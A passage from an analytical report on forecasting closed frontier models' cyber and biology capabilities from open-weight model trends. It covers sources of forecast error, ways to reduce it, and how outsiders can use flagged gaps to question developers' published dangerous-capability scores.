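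The study also found that pairwise judging stayed about as accurate when a model was stronger than every reference model, while the other methods' errors grew. Removing the strongest models from the reference set hurt accuracy much more than removing the weakest. Both results suggest that outsiders should focus on testing the best open-weight models they can get instead of adding many weak ones.

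The predictions were less accurate when the training recipe changed than when models became stronger. For the first reasoning models of early 2025, the mathematics predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a task of average discrimination (a slope of 1), this underestimates the odds of success by a factor of 8 to 20. These were open-weight models predicted mostly from other open-weight models, so closed access did not cause the error. Calibration could fail in the same way for a closed model trained by a new method, and outsiders might not know that the method had changed.

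AISI similarly warned in July 2026 that its comparison of open-weight and closed models does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The warning is about forecasting open-weight models, but predicting closed models from open-weight ones has the same weakness, because a trend fitted to models from before a jump contains no information about the jump.

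One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, repeated much of the jump within weeks, nearly matching Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the arrival of openly available models with that kind of skill. A trend that included GLM-5.3 would have predicted far more hacking ability for closed models in September than the July trend did. But the best closed models had also improved. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a similar but not identical set.

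The size of the transfer error also depends on the skill. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws on CyberGym (84.5% against 83.8%) but almost 24 points behind at exploiting flaws on ExploitBench. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in August 2025. These comparisons are not adjusted for general ability, so they don't measure residuals, but they do suggest that an outsider shouldn't apply an error estimated in cyber to biology. AISI likewise warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

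### Ways to reduce the error

Using held-out general tests instead of public ones corrects for inflated scores. In the worked example, the open-weight models would score 74 instead of 80 on a held-out test, the fitted line would be D = G − 40, and the prediction for the unfiltered closed model would be correct. The test must cover many skills, and testers must run open-weight and closed models under the same conditions. CAISI's private PortBench meets the second requirement but covers only software. Held-out general tests do not correct for filtering, distillation or special cyber training, which change the dangerous skill itself.

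A statistical model can also give each family its own offset, u:

D = a + bG + u_family + error.

*Sloth* (2024), a study of scaling laws across families, explains that a method that ignores families is less accurate but applies to new ones, while a method that estimates separate coefficients for each family needs several models from each. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that families scale differently, but that one training run from a new family is sometimes enough for a prediction if researchers take the other parameters from earlier work. That study predicted performance in training, so its result may not apply to dangerous skills.

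One trusted test of an earlier closed model can be used in the same spirit. Suppose that family offsets have a standard deviation of 5 points and single models scatter around their family by 4. If the earlier model was 8 points above the trend, the best estimate of the family's offset is

8 × 25 / (25 + 16) ≈ 4.9 points.

Using an earlier score from the same family reduces the uncertainty of the prediction for its next model from 6.4 points to 5.1. This modest gain depends on the earlier score being independent of the developer. If a company always under-reported by 8 points, an offset estimated from its own reports would include those 8 points, and the under-reporting would look normal. Offsets can also change quickly, because post-training alone can greatly raise a model's cyber skill, as it did for GLM-5.3.

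Outsiders can get more realistic prediction intervals by leaving out whole model families. For example, they can fit the trend without any of Alibaba's models, predict the results for all of those models, and repeat this for every other family. Leaving out one model at a time understates the errors, because other models from the same family stay in the calibration set. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this kind of check on ordinary tasks, testing its predictions on held-out model families and training datasets.

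Leaving out each of six open-weight families in turn gives only six errors. If a new family were a random draw from the same population, its error would exceed the largest of the six about one time in seven. To get an interval that fails only one time in twenty, outsiders would need 19 families, more than exist near the frontier. This test also measures only how much open-weight families differ from each other, so it can't reveal a difference between open-weight models as a group and closed ones.

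Measuring that difference requires closed models that someone other than the developer has tested. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers three: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders can use such models as anchors to estimate r̄_closed − r̄_open and add it to the prediction. In the ExploitBench example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were on average 9 points above the open-weight line. Adding 9 points would correct the line for similar models, but it would raise the prediction for Fable 5 only from 36% to 45%, which is still 33 points too low. Anchors therefore have to be about as strong as the model under review, which means they have to be recent. Governments also depend on developers for access to versions without filters, and two companies supplied all three of CAISI's closed anchors.

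A developer could disclose what testing can't reveal, including which subjects it filtered, how much text it removed, and how a small filtered model compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. It could also name the models whose outputs it used for training and say whether it collected answers about hacking or virology. An outsider would then know the direction of the expected residual and have some idea of its size. If the developer says only that it filtered harmful content, outsiders can't estimate the size, and if nobody verifies that claim, it could serve as an excuse for a low score.

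Of these remedies, government-tested anchors come closest to addressing the transfer assumption, because they directly measure the difference between the groups. The others mostly narrow the causes of that difference or give a better idea of the uncertainty.

### What a flagged residual justifies

When a published score falls well below the prediction, an outsider has grounds to question the developer, but not to conclude that it misreported. Suppose that 10 of 100 reports understate a dangerous capability and the check flags 8 of them. Suppose it also flags 9 of the 90 accurate reports, because the developers filtered their data or the trend was wrong. Only 8 of the 17 flagged reports, or 47%, would understate the capability, and some of those 8 might do so because of careless testing.

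An outsider can ask the developer which version of the model it tested, whether it counted refusals as failures, what token budget and tools it allowed, which tests it ran but left out, and what it filtered from the training data. The outsider can check some of the answers against the model's other scores. Filtering biology data should leave the cyber score near its predicted value, while a weak test set-up may lower both the biology and cyber scores. If the answers don't explain the gap, the next step is for a government institute or another independent tester to run the same test on the closed model, with refusals and filters removed as far as possible.

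The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. A baseline calibrated on open-weight models probably underestimates the hacking ability of the strongest closed models, so a developer whose report matches the prediction may have left out a large part of what its model can do.
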